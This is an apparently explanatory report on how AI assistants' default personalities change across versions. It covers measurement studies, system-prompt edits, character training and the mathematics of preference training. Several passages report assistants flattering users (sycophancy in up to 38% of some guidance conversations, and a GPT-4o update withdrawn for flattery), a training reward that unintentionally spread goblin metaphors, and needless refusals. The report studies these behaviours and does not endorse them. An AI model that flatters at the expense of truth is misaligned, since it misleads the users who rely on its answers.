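# Why AI assistants' personalities grow blander over successive versions, and what is lost

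## What an assistant's personality is and who sets it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude; others include Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion. Each chatbot runs on a model, a large network that has learned to produce text. The companies replace these models often, and the new model usually answers in a somewhat different manner. Many users think the assistants are getting duller, with fewer jokes, fewer opinions and less to distinguish one from another. People who make this complaint often mean different things by it, and whether they are right depends partly on what counts as a personality.

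### Manner as distinct from ability

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for measuring how models differ, defines a personality trait as any characteristic of a model's responses that sets them apart from other models' responses and that people do not commonly regard as a capability. Writing style therefore counts as a personality trait, but coding skill does not. The paper illustrates this with several models' answers to a question about the acronym HTTP. Every model gave its meaning correctly, but GPT-5.5 was brief, the Claude and Mistral models added bold type and emojis, and Claude's answer was the longest.

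Personality here means the lasting traits of manner, not ability, that distinguish one assistant's answers from another's. The default personality is the manner a user meets without changing any settings. Both terms are comparative, so if every assistant opened with a compliment, that habit would no longer be part of any one assistant's personality. The definition also includes traits that are partly a matter of content, such as whether an assistant volunteers opinions, because they distinguish one assistant from another.

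Researchers were quick to try psychologists' personality tests on language models. They usually use the Big Five, a questionnaire that scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. It misses much of what users notice. Findeis and colleagues point out that such tests do not cover an answer's length or formatting, whether it ends with a follow-up question, or whether it is a refusal.

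A deeper problem is that a questionnaire only collects self-descriptions. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reported that models gave stable answers about their own traits, but that those answers did not consistently predict what the models did. Because the tests' human vocabulary might explain the mismatch, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 new items about habits peculiar to chatbots, such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers, and put each item to 25 models 30 times. Separately, 151 people rated samples of the same models' replies to ordinary prompts. The average correlation between self-description and rating was .09, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The raters' scores correlated at .51 with those of a panel of AI judges, so the raters were not just guessing. The correlation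 between self-description and rating was highest for wordiness, at .40, though even that figure is shaky with only 25 models.

Narrower questions predict behavior somewhat better. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on risk-taking, honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias. Big Five scores predicted almost nothing. Questions about the specific behavior predicted it about as well as they do in people on every task except implicit bias, but only when the questions and the task were in the same conversation. Much of the link disappeared when they were in separate conversations. So anyone who wants to know whether an assistant has become blander has to look at its answers rather than ask it to describe itself.

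### The layers, from text predictor to memory

A company can set an assistant's manner in several places, each on top of the last. One short question shows what each of them contributes: "Do ants farm fungi?", which OpenAI uses as an example in its help pages. (Some do. Leafcutter ants grow a fungus on chewed leaves and eat it.)

An assistant is built on a network that has learned, from vast amounts of internet text, to predict how a passage continues. This base model has no default personality, as Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains. It imitates whatever author the preceding text suggests. Asked for the capital of France, it may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to come in lists. Similarly, the question about ants might produce a question about termites, an answer in the voice of a children's encyclopedia, or a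 forum quarrel.

Post-training turns the text predictor into an assistant with a particular manner. In the basic recipe OpenAI described in early 2022, it trained a model on example chats that people had written, then hired 40 contractors to rank alternative answers, and used the rankings to train the model to produce answers like the high-ranked ones. The ranking step is preference training, which is post-training that rewards the answers people prefer, or that models standing in for them score highly. Companies commonly use a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which answer raters would choose and whose score guides the training. After post-training, the model answers the question about ants, probably in a courteous and well-organized way if the raters liked that. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* describes the process as refining one character, the Assistant, out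 of the many that a text predictor can play.

Some companies also deliberately train a model to have a particular character, which is called character training. *Open Character Training* (2025) demonstrates one version with 11 different personas on three small open models. The researchers write a description of the character by hand, called a constitution. They use it to generate pairs of answers and train the model to favor the better answer in each pair. Then they generate texts in which the model reflects on itself, and train on those as well. A model trained this way on a sarcastic constitution would presumably be rude without being asked. A character can also develop by accident. Sharan Maiya, who led an open-source project of this kind, told Understanding AI that "every piece of fine-tuning is character training"; even a model trained further only on math probably picks up the persona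 of someone who is good at math.

The next layer is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company gives the model before the user's first message. A company can rewrite these without retraining the model. Anthropic publishes successive versions for its chat app, and *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of one such page, shows the instructions changing while the model stayed the same. In the version of July 24, Anthropic asks for a warm tone. By October 30 it had kept that request and added a paragraph asking Claude to write plainly, in short, direct sentences, and to avoid "mannered devices" such as asides between dashes. Someone who asked about ants in July and again in November could well have received a plainer answer the second time and concluded that Anthropic had swapped the model, when it had only edited the prompt.

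Outsiders can follow such edits only in part. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, keeps a public record of the changes, and notes that Anthropic does not publish the prompts for its coding tool or some of the blocks that the chat app adds for particular features. Most of the character is also written down outside the prompt. The constitution that Anthropic uses in training is more than 35,000 tokens (word-pieces) long, which Willison puts at over ten times the length of the published prompt for Claude Opus 4.5.

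Companies also let users make some choices on top of the system prompt. One is a preset, a ready-made personality that the user selects in the settings. ChatGPT has six besides the default, which OpenAI describes as "clear and neutral". In OpenAI's samples, the default answer calls some ants "tiny mushroom farmers" and explains how the farming works. Efficient gives the facts in a few flat sentences. Cynical gives much the same facts and adds that most people cannot keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. OpenAI says a preset changes only how ChatGPT communicates, not its abilities or safety rules. The samples mostly support this, since they all agree that some ants farm, but the Quirky answer jokes about mushroom ranches without explaining the farming.

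Finally, memory can shape an assistant's personality by carrying facts and preferences from earlier conversations into later ones. OpenAI warns that a saved preference for serious, professional replies may override a preset. A user who once asked for no jokes, forgot about it and later selected the Cynical preset might never see its humor. Anthropic has a similar feature, on by default for individual subscribers according to its *Release notes* (2026), and users can edit the list of remembered topics. Two people using the same version may therefore encounter rather different personalities.

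The layers also affect one another, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows. ChatGPT once had a preset called Nerdy, and during training OpenAI rewarded answers that suited it. The reward unintentionally favored metaphors with goblins and gremlins in them. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. In training, however, the habit grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers written without the Nerdy prompt, so the preset also changed how ChatGPT wrote to people who had never chosen it. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026. By then its next model, GPT-5.5, was already in training and had picked up the habit too, so the company added an instruction to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit without removing it from the model.

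### Lost traits, lookalike rivals and lost warmth

Someone who says that assistants have lost their personality may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Flattening is a decline in humor, stated opinion or distinctiveness from one version of a product to the next. The test is to give the old and new versions the same prompts, both on default settings. A company that removes jokes from the default and offers them as a preset has flattened the default personality, even though the product as a whole now has a wider range.

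Convergence means that assistants from different companies become more alike, so showing it requires comparing them with each other at more than one date. Two assistants could both become funnier and still converge if they adopted the same sort of humor, and one could turn dull while its competitors stayed the same. Findeis and colleagues followed Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini models over about a year and found some traits converging and others diverging.

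Warmth is a single trait, and an assistant can lose it and still have plenty of character. The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls* describes OpenAI settings that let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down separately. The Cynical preset is much less warm than the default, but it isn't bland. If users in a survey rate a new version as colder, that is evidence about its warmth, and perhaps about what they miss, but it doesn't show whether the assistant has become less distinctive.

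### When the assistant gets worse at its job

A change in personality is different from a loss of ability, though users can find the two hard to tell apart. In the spring of 2026, many users of Claude began to complain that the quality of its work had deteriorated, above all in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* quoted a post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", and reported widespread speculation that Anthropic had deliberately weakened it to save computing power. Fortune (2026) reported that several users had canceled their subscriptions.

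In late April Anthropic published its explanation, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. On March 4 it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works on a problem before answering, because long pauses made Claude Code look frozen. From March 26 a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so Claude continued with less and less record of why it was doing what it was doing. On April 16 Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that capped the length of Claude's messages. By April 20 it had fixed the bug and reversed the other two changes. Developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's programming interface had seen no change, which suggests that the fault lay in the product built around the models.

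Axios mentioned that people may also get used to what once amazed them and start to notice the flaws. That can't fully explain the reports, since Anthropic found real causes. But the company admitted that it had struggled at first to tell the reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and that its own tests had not reproduced the problem. Users were right that something had changed, though they were wrong about the motive if Anthropic's account is accurate.

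The cap on length makes it harder to separate manner from ability. Brevity is a matter of manner, yet when Anthropic tested the prompt line by line on a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had already observed that Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it better at hard problems. This was a strict limit in a coding tool, and the drop was small, so it doesn't show that every change of tone reduces ability. Still, when a company says a new style leaves abilities unchanged, the claim needs testing.

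### Flattery and refusals

People confuse two other behaviors with personality. One is sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Anthropic's working test, quoted by Willison, is whether Claude pushes back, holds its position when challenged, praises ideas in proportion to their merit and speaks frankly. In a study of people seeking personal guidance, the company found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

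An assistant can be sycophantic in any style. If a user insists that ants do not farm fungi, a chatty assistant and a curt one may both give in, while a warm one can hold its ground. People confuse sycophancy with warmth because a company that trains flattery out of a model may also remove some of the friendliness that users liked. Sycophancy also varies more than a trait of manner should. Kocielnik and colleagues found that a model's sycophantic behavior in one conversation did not carry over to the next, because it depended so heavily on the immediate context. One model may still be more sycophantic than another on average.

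Refusals vary in manner as much as answers do. Willison reproduces an example from the system prompt of Claude Fable 5.1 in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. Claude takes half a sentence to decline to draw Sonic, who is under copyright, and offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. An assistant that never refused anything could be much duller. Contreras's questionnaire weakly supports this. The models' self-described caution was almost unrelated to the other four traits, but their self-descriptions matched their behavior poorly. A refusal does remove whatever the assistant would otherwise have said, which matters most when the user wanted an opinion. Anthropic's prompt for Opus 5 lets Claude keep its views on contested political topics to itself. A policy of withholding the assistant's own view on contested questions is called reticence, and an assistant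 can follow it while remaining warm, curious and funny about everything else.

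## What changed from version to version, as measured

Researchers have only occasionally given the same prompts to successive versions of an assistant and compared the answers. The clearest decline they have recorded is in how often assistants state opinions, and it dates from 2023.

### GPT-4 stops answering opinion polls

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models behind ChatGPT. It gave them the same tasks through OpenAI's programming interface, with the default system prompt. One task asked them to pick the best single option for each of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of the questions in March and 22.1% in June. Asked about America's future standing in the world, the March version chose the answer that the country would become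 less important, while the June version called the question subjective and replied, "As an AI, I don't have personal opinions".

GPT-3.5 kept answering almost every opinion question, and its response rate rose by 2%. But about 27% of its answers changed between the March and June versions, whereas running the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June.

GPT-4's drop is flattening in the sense that it stated its opinion less often on the same prompts and default settings. The cause is less certain. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4 had also become worse at following instructions in general. When they told it not to say sorry or mention being an AI, the March version complied on 74% of a set of sensitive questions and the June version on 19%. GPT-4 might therefore also have ignored the request to pick one option. But the reason it gave, that the question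 was subjective, looks more like a new policy of reticence. GPT-4 also directly answered fewer of 100 questions that it was supposed to decline, down from 21% to 5%, and its replies to them shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. In June it mostly just apologized, whereas in March it had tended to explain its refusals.

All these results come from one update of one model, and from poll questions that few users would ask. They don't cover jokes or warmth, for which the best evidence is more recent.

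### Comparing answers in pairs

Feedback Forensics, the toolkit whose definition of a personality trait this report uses, can measure how manner changes across versions. Findeis and colleagues took 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. They sent each prompt to ten models from the Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini families and paired every answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt. For each of 40 traits, such as "has a friendlier tone" or "uses more humour", a judge model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the answer that showed more of the trait or decided that the trait did not distinguish the two.

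The score for a trait is called its strength, and it combines two quantities. Relevance is the share of pairs in which the judge picked one answer over the other. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement here means the judge picked the tested model's answer over GPT-4o's. Since the answers are in random order, chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula reduces to κ = 2 × agreement − 1. Strength is κ × relevance.

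Suppose the judge finds friendliness relevant in 250 of the 500 pairs, and picks the new model's answer as friendlier in 190 of them and GPT-4o's in 60. Relevance is 250/500, or 0.5. Agreement is 190/250, or 0.76, so κ is 0.52 and strength is 0.26. The number of relevant pairs cancels out, so strength is also wins minus losses, divided by all the pairs, or (190 − 60)/500 = 0.26. GPT-5's actual friendliness score is 0.26, but the split between wins and losses here is invented. A score of zero means that the model is about as friendly as GPT-4o, or that the trait hardly came up.

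A rare trait therefore can never score high. In a separate sample of 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations, the same judge found humor relevant in only 5% of pairs. If the proportion was similar here, a model that was funnier than GPT-4o every time humor was relevant would still score just 0.05. Strength also depends only on which answer won, not by how much, so a slightly warmer answer counts as much as a far warmer one.

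Another weakness is the judge. Two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs, and when both they and the judge marked a trait as relevant, the two sides picked the same answer 88% of the time on average. But the researchers checked only ten traits, which did not include humor, friendliness or originality. Findeis and colleagues therefore repeated the model comparison with a judge from another company, Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives both sets of scores relative to GPT-4o, Gemini's first, then Claude's.

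| Model | Friendlier tone | Compliments the user's question | More humor | More creative and original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.26 / 0.43 | 0.20 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.22 | 0.13 / 0.64 |
| GPT-5.1 | −0.18 / −0.17 | −0.10 / −0.13 | −0.01 / 0.06 | −0.05 / −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.14 / 0.44 | 0.00 / −0.02 | 0.03 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.49 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.34 / 0.73 |
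| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.10 / 0.05 | −0.03 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.29 | 0.26 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.04 / 0.24 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.75 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.17 / −0.13 | −0.07 / −0.08 | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.02 / 0.24 | −0.02 / 0.02 | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.12 / 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.09 / 0.22 | −0.05 / 0.02 | 0.04 / 0.20 | 0.14 / 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.01 / 0.29 | −0.01 / −0.01 | 0.06 / 0.32 | 0.20 / 0.65 |

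### Three families, three histories

ChatGPT changed more than Claude or Gemini. For each of 40 traits, Findeis and colleagues took the largest difference between any two models in a family, then averaged these differences. The average was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini, even though the three ChatGPT models were released closer together than the models in the other two families. Much of the change was in layout and length. GPT-5 used bold and italics far more than GPT-4o (0.69) and GPT-5.1 far less (−0.50), and GPT-5.1's answers were almost always the shorter ones. Without the four traits for wordiness, conciseness, structure and bold type, ChatGPT still changed the most but by a smaller margin, with averages of about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.12 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude.

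The average measures movement in any direction, so it can't show whether ChatGPT became blander. The individual traits suggest that it did for a while. Both judges found GPT-5.1 less friendly, less enthusiastic and less emotional than GPT-4o and GPT-5, and somewhat less original. GPT-5.3, the next model in the comparison, largely reversed this flattening. It regained most of the friendliness, used more casual language than either predecessor and, according to the Claude judge, showed a good deal more humor.

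Gemini 2.5 Pro complimented the user's question far more often than GPT-4o did (0.55), but its successors did so about as often as GPT-4o. Over the same period, friendliness fell from 0.48 to −0.10 and enthusiasm from 0.36 to 0.01, before both recovered a little in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Humor didn't change according to the Gemini judge, and originality fell only slightly. The change was almost entirely a loss of warmth, and some of that warmth was probably sycophancy that few people would want back.

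Claude's scores contradict the complaint that assistants grow blander. Its humor and originality scores rose with each model tested, slightly according to the Gemini judge and steeply according to the Claude judge. The Claude judge does not appear to favor its own family on humor, since it raised the ChatGPT models' scores even more than Claude's. The last step in the series goes from a Sonnet model to the larger Opus, so part of the gain there may come from size and not from a change in Anthropic's training.

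The two judges can differ a lot on the size of an effect and occasionally on its direction. The Gemini judge scored Gemini 2.5 Pro as much more polite than GPT-4o (0.47), while the Claude judge scored it as less polite (−0.22). Findeis and colleagues estimate that changing the judge typically shifts the gap between two families on a trait by about 0.1, and by up to 0.54 in the worst case. But where both judges found a significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. The table is therefore fairly reliable for broad movements but not for small gaps between companies.

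### Why GPT-5 scored as friendly

Both judges rated GPT-5 friendlier than GPT-4o, although many users called GPT-5 cold and mechanical when it replaced GPT-4o in August 2025. The Gemini judge picked GPT-5's answer as the friendlier one about 130 more times in 500 than it picked GPT-4o's.

Part of the explanation may be that users were comparing different models from the ones tested. The test used the November 20, 2024 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI kept revising GPT-4o in ChatGPT after that date, and in the spring of 2025 it withdrew one update because of its flattery. The version people were used to by August may have been warmer than the November one. The GPT-5 in the test has no date in its name, so it isn't clear that it behaved like the one users met in the first week. The test also didn't include ChatGPT's system prompt or anyone's saved memories.

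The prompts also matter, because they date from the summer of 2024 and each received only one answer. Someone who had talked to GPT-4o every evening for months about a divorce or a novel in progress would judge its successor by how it continued those conversations. Because strength doesn't account for the size of a difference, GPT-5 could have been slightly friendlier on hundreds of everyday questions and much colder on the few that people cared about, and still have scored higher.

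The judges and the users may also have defined friendliness differently. GPT-5 ended with a follow-up question far more often than GPT-4o (0.46), and the Gemini judge rated it as engaging more actively with the user (0.53). A language model may well count an offer of further help as friendly, but a person who gets the same offer after every answer can find it scripted.

*Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction* (2025) scored nine OpenAI models on warmth and formality, and GPT-5 got exactly zero on both. The paper presents this as objective support for users' complaints. But GPT-5's answers in that test averaged 8 in length, against 1,018 for GPT-4o. Whatever the unit, answers that short contain almost nothing to score, most likely because the majority were empty or cut off. So neither test settles whether the users were right. Their complaints are good evidence that many people missed something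 in GPT-4o, but it doesn't seem to have been the average friendliness of single answers.

### Similar ideals at different companies

If assistants from rival companies also became more alike, a disappointed user would gain little by switching. *Same Voice, Different Lab* (Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo, 2026) compared nine models from nine developers, including GPT-5.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast. Its method and list of 144 traits come from *Open Character Training*. A system prompt gives the model two traits, say "poetic" and "structured", and tells it to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answers a message, and a judge guesses which trait it chose. Each model did this 10,256 times. Krishna and colleagues used the choices to calculate Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. A trait's score rises when it is chosen over another, and rises more if the other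 trait has a high score.

The resulting rankings were similar. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.763, where 1 means an identical order of traits and 0 means no relation. It ranged from 0.636 for Qwen and Trinity to 0.906 for Claude and GPT-5.1. The rankings matched most closely on the traits the models favored, such as "systematic" and "methodical", and fairly well on those they avoided. They differed most in the middle, on traits like "poetic", "contemplative" and "playful". Every model preferred the traits of a competent assistant to creative ones. This preference was strongest in GPT-5.1, while the models from Mistral, xAI and Alibaba came closer to treating the two groups alike.

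Krishna and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the same test. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, "poetic" fell from 29th place to 124th, and "enthusiastic" dropped 47 places. "Patient" rose from 79th to 17th, and "structured" from 9th to 1st. GPT-5.1's rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.831, which is lower than their correlation with those of a competitor's model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

That is the strongest evidence for flattening in ChatGPT after 2023, and it fits the low scores that GPT-5.1 received from Findeis and colleagues. But the comparison stops at GPT-5.1, the least friendly of the three later ChatGPT models, so it misses the recovery in GPT-5.3. The method also measures what a model chooses when asked to play a part, which may differ from how it behaves by default. For example, all nine models ranked "sycophantic" among their bottom 15 traits, but a model can rank the trait low and still flatter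 people, as Anthropic's own figures on personal guidance show.

All these measurements date from early 2026, so they show that the assistants are similar but not that they are converging.

### Alike in content, less so in manner

The scores from Findeis and colleagues allow a rough comparison over time. Among the earliest models they tested from each family, excluding GPT-4o, the friendliest and least friendly were 0.65 apart, compared with 0.15 among the latest. For compliments, the gap shrank from 0.62 to 0.04. Both gaps also narrow with the Claude judge, but by less. The gap in wordiness grew from 1.00 to 1.17, because ChatGPT's answers became much shorter while Gemini's stayed long. The companies seem to have settled on a similar level of warmth, but not on how much an assistant should write. Since all the scores are relative to GPT-4o, equal scores don't guarantee that two models sound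 the same, but they rule out the large differences of a year earlier.

In a larger study, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They took one release a year from each of five families, from 2024 to 2026, and collected 30 answers from each model to each of 279 open-ended prompts. They compared the answers on 25 measures, from overall meaning to punctuation. Answers from different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 measures that changed significantly. Vocabulary and the stock phrases that open and close an answer diverged, the closing phrases most of all. But the distance in overall meaning shrank by 10%, which agrees with earlier work that found convergence, and the distance in the use of lists shrank by 40%.

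The same study may explain why users might feel that assistants are converging even though most measures show otherwise. Qiu and colleagues asked eight people to rate how alike pairs of answers were. Their judgments of form depended most on lists, length, headers and paragraphs, and little on opening and closing phrases. Models converged on lists and paragraphing, which the raters weighed heavily, and diverged on details the raters barely noticed. Length is an exception, because models diverged on it even though the raters noticed it. The models in this study were mostly small, and none was a leading commercial assistant, so the pattern may not hold for ChatGPT or Claude.

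For *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models, including commercial ones, for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time, whereas only 31% of people in an older American survey had named it first. When asked to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh scored each model in bits by how surprising its answers were given the other models' answers. One more bit means the answers were half as likely on average. GPT models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Gemini, Grok and Qwen models also became more predictable. Claude models fell to 1.00 with Opus 4.5, the lowest score of all, but the decline then partly reversed, with Sonnet 5.5 scoring 1.98 and Opus 5.5 scoring 1.35.

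Here too the trend is weaker than it first appears, because newer releases in the sample include more small, fast models. When Parikh compared models of the same tier, there was no reliable decline across the six main providers combined. Some of the conformity may come from step-by-step reasoning. Of 25 models that can run with it on or off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The scores also measure only which word a model chose, not its tone or style, so two assistants could both say "oak" and have very different personalities.

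Models have also become more alike in what they pick out as important. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and people would highlight in 120 web documents. Agreement beyond chance was 0.056 between two models from 2024 and 0.178 between two from 2026, more than four times the level between two human readers. This convergence affects the content of a summary more than its voice.

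### Were the older assistants more uniform?

Some people who read a lot of model output have the opposite impression, that older models were more repetitive. In *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)*, the blogger nostalgebraist wrote in April 2026 that older chat models seem strikingly "mode-collapsed" beside Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, meaning that they keep falling back on the same few kinds of answer. The post describes older models as writing to a template, with sentences and paragraphs of similar length, and seeming to go through the motions of a conversation. It says recent models make sudden turns and change their minds partway. The blogger thinks personality has changed in a similar way, becoming less coherent as the models have grown more capable.

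If that is right, nostalgia for the vivid older assistants is partly misplaced. It would also explain how a model can be livelier from line to line and still appear to have less personality. Users can grow fond of a predictable character, even a somewhat formulaic one. An assistant that is earnest one day and flippant the next is more varied, but it is harder to get to know as a character.

These are one reader's impressions, according to the post's title, and the available measurements don't clearly support them. Qiu and colleagues found that a model's repeated answers to the same prompt had become more alike between 2024 and 2026 on 17 of the 22 measures that changed. Opus 4.6, one of the two models that nostalgebraist cites as less uniform, is among the most conventional of Parikh's 105 models. Neither result refutes the post, because a model could give nearly the same answer every time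 and still fill it with twists, and a one-word test can't detect a change of mind halfway through a paragraph. A fair test would score long conversations with old and new versions for how consistently each version keeps up a character.

So far, there is good evidence of flattening in two cases, both in OpenAI's models. GPT-4 offered fewer opinions in 2023, and expressiveness declined from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. Claude's rising humor and the recovery in GPT-5.3 are evidence against a general decline. The loss of warmth is clearest in Gemini, though much of the lost warmth was flattery. There is good evidence that models are converging in the content of their answers and the priorities they express. The evidence for convergence in manner is patchy, and is strongest for friendliness and compliments in the three big commercial families.

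## How preference training narrows humor and style

A common explanation for bland assistants is that companies train them to please the average rater. The mathematics of preference training partly supports this, because it shows how an answer that a minority loves can almost disappear. The evidence that this has happened to humor is weaker, and much of the narrowing begins before raters compare any answers.

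### From paired answers to a tuned model

Preference training starts with a rater, who may be a person or another model, picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. A reward model then learns to predict such choices. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that every answer has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

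P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins about 73% of the time.

Next, the company adjusts the model so that its answers earn higher scores. Without any restraint the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate, so the training also penalizes movement away from the starting model. It tries to maximize

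average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the standard solution. Exactly one set of probabilities maximizes this quantity:

new probability = old probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model but has the same optimum.

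### A joke that a quarter of the raters love

Suppose a model has three ways of answering the question about whether ants farm fungi. It can explain the matter plainly, add a mildly witty remark, or make an odd joke. With invented rewards and β = 0.1, the formula gives these results:

| Answer | Old probability | Average reward | Old probability × exp(reward/0.1) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
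| Plain | 50% | 1.0 | 11,013 | 81% |
| Mildly witty | 30% | 0.9 | 2,431 | 18% |
| Odd joke | 20% | 0.6 | 81 | 0.6% |

The witty answer scores only a tenth of a point less than the plain one, but its share of answers falls by two fifths. The joke's share falls from one in five to about one in 170.

The raters disagreed about the joke. Its 0.6 is the average of 1.8 from the quarter who love it and 0.2 from everyone else (0.25 × 1.8 + 0.75 × 0.2). For that quarter, it is easily the best of the three answers, but the tuned model hardly ever gives it to them.

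The size of this effect depends on β. With the same raters and β = 1, the three answers end up with probabilities of 55%, 30% and 15%, so the assistant still sometimes tells the joke. With β = 0.05, the joke appears in about one answer in 8,000. A second round of training that starts from the tuned model and uses the same rewards has the same effect as halving β. A company that built each version on the last could therefore make its assistant steadily plainer even if raters' tastes never changed. The recovery of warmth in GPT-5.3 suggests that the effect doesn't simply compound like this across real versions, presumably because companies also change their data and aims.

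The choice of raters matters just as much. If 40% of raters loved the joke instead of 25%, it would end at 6%. If 50% loved it, it would end at 25%, which is more than it started with.

Averaging different people's preferences also reduces variety. Suppose the company trained one model for the people who love the joke and another for everyone else, and the two groups agreed about the other answers. The first model would tell the joke more than 99% of the time and the second almost never. Each model's answers would vary little, but about a quarter of all answers from the two models would contain the joke.

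Collecting votes on pairs can penalize a minority's favorite even more than averaging scores does because a vote, unlike an average, doesn't reflect how much the fans love the joke. If everyone votes by taste, the joke beats the plain answer 25% of the time, whether its fans would rate it 1.8 or 18. The Bradley–Terry model converts that 25% into a gap of about 1.1 points, compared with 0.4 in the table. At β = 0.1, the joke would then appear less than once in 100,000 answers.

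Researchers disagree about how well the penalty prevents mode collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability, and treats this as protection against collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counters that maximizing average reward creates the pressure to collapse, and that the penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The second view is closer to the truth for users, who are unlikely to see a joke that turns up once in 170 attempts.

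The same paper proposes dividing each answer's reward by its current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. The three answers would then end at 40%, 36% and 24%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024), which calls the extreme case "preference collapse", proposes a different penalty, designed to match the spread of preferences. The collapse therefore results from a particular objective, not from learning from ratings in general. But an alternative that keeps a divisive joke will also keep some answers that nearly everyone dislikes.

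### What raters reward in practice

Human raters don't seem to dislike jokes. Findeis and colleagues compared people's votes with a judge model's labels in three public collections of ratings. In the 5% of Chatbot Arena pairs where the two answers differed in humor, the funnier answer won about 69% of the time (kappa = 0.38). But such pairs are so rare that the strength of humor across the whole collection was just 0.02.

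In PRISM, a collection of about 8,000 conversations focused on controversial and value-laden topics, raters slightly preferred the less funny answer. Humor was relevant in 1% of pairs, and the funnier answer won about 42% of those (kappa −0.16). This result comes from only about 80 pairs, and the strength rounds to zero. In MultiPref, the third collection, humor was relevant in 2% of pairs, and raters favored it about as clearly as in Chatbot Arena.

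A reward model trained on such votes would learn much more about layout than about humor. Raters in Chatbot Arena most rewarded structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16), followed by factual correctness, examples and confident statements. They rewarded creativity and originality mildly (0.07). PRISM's raters favored formal language (0.17) and politeness (0.15) and marked down casual language (−0.05). Jokes tend to be written in casual language, so training on votes like these could make an assistant less funny even though few raters had voted against a joke.

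The 5% figure depends on the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave GPT-5.3 a humor score of 0.46. That score is possible only if Haiku marked a difference in humor in at least 46% of those pairs, so it might well find more humor in the Arena votes too.

The votes also don't show why people chose an answer. Someone who picked the funnier answer may have picked it because it was longer. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar voting site run by the French government, warns that some visitors may not read both answers carefully and may choose by length, tone or formatting.

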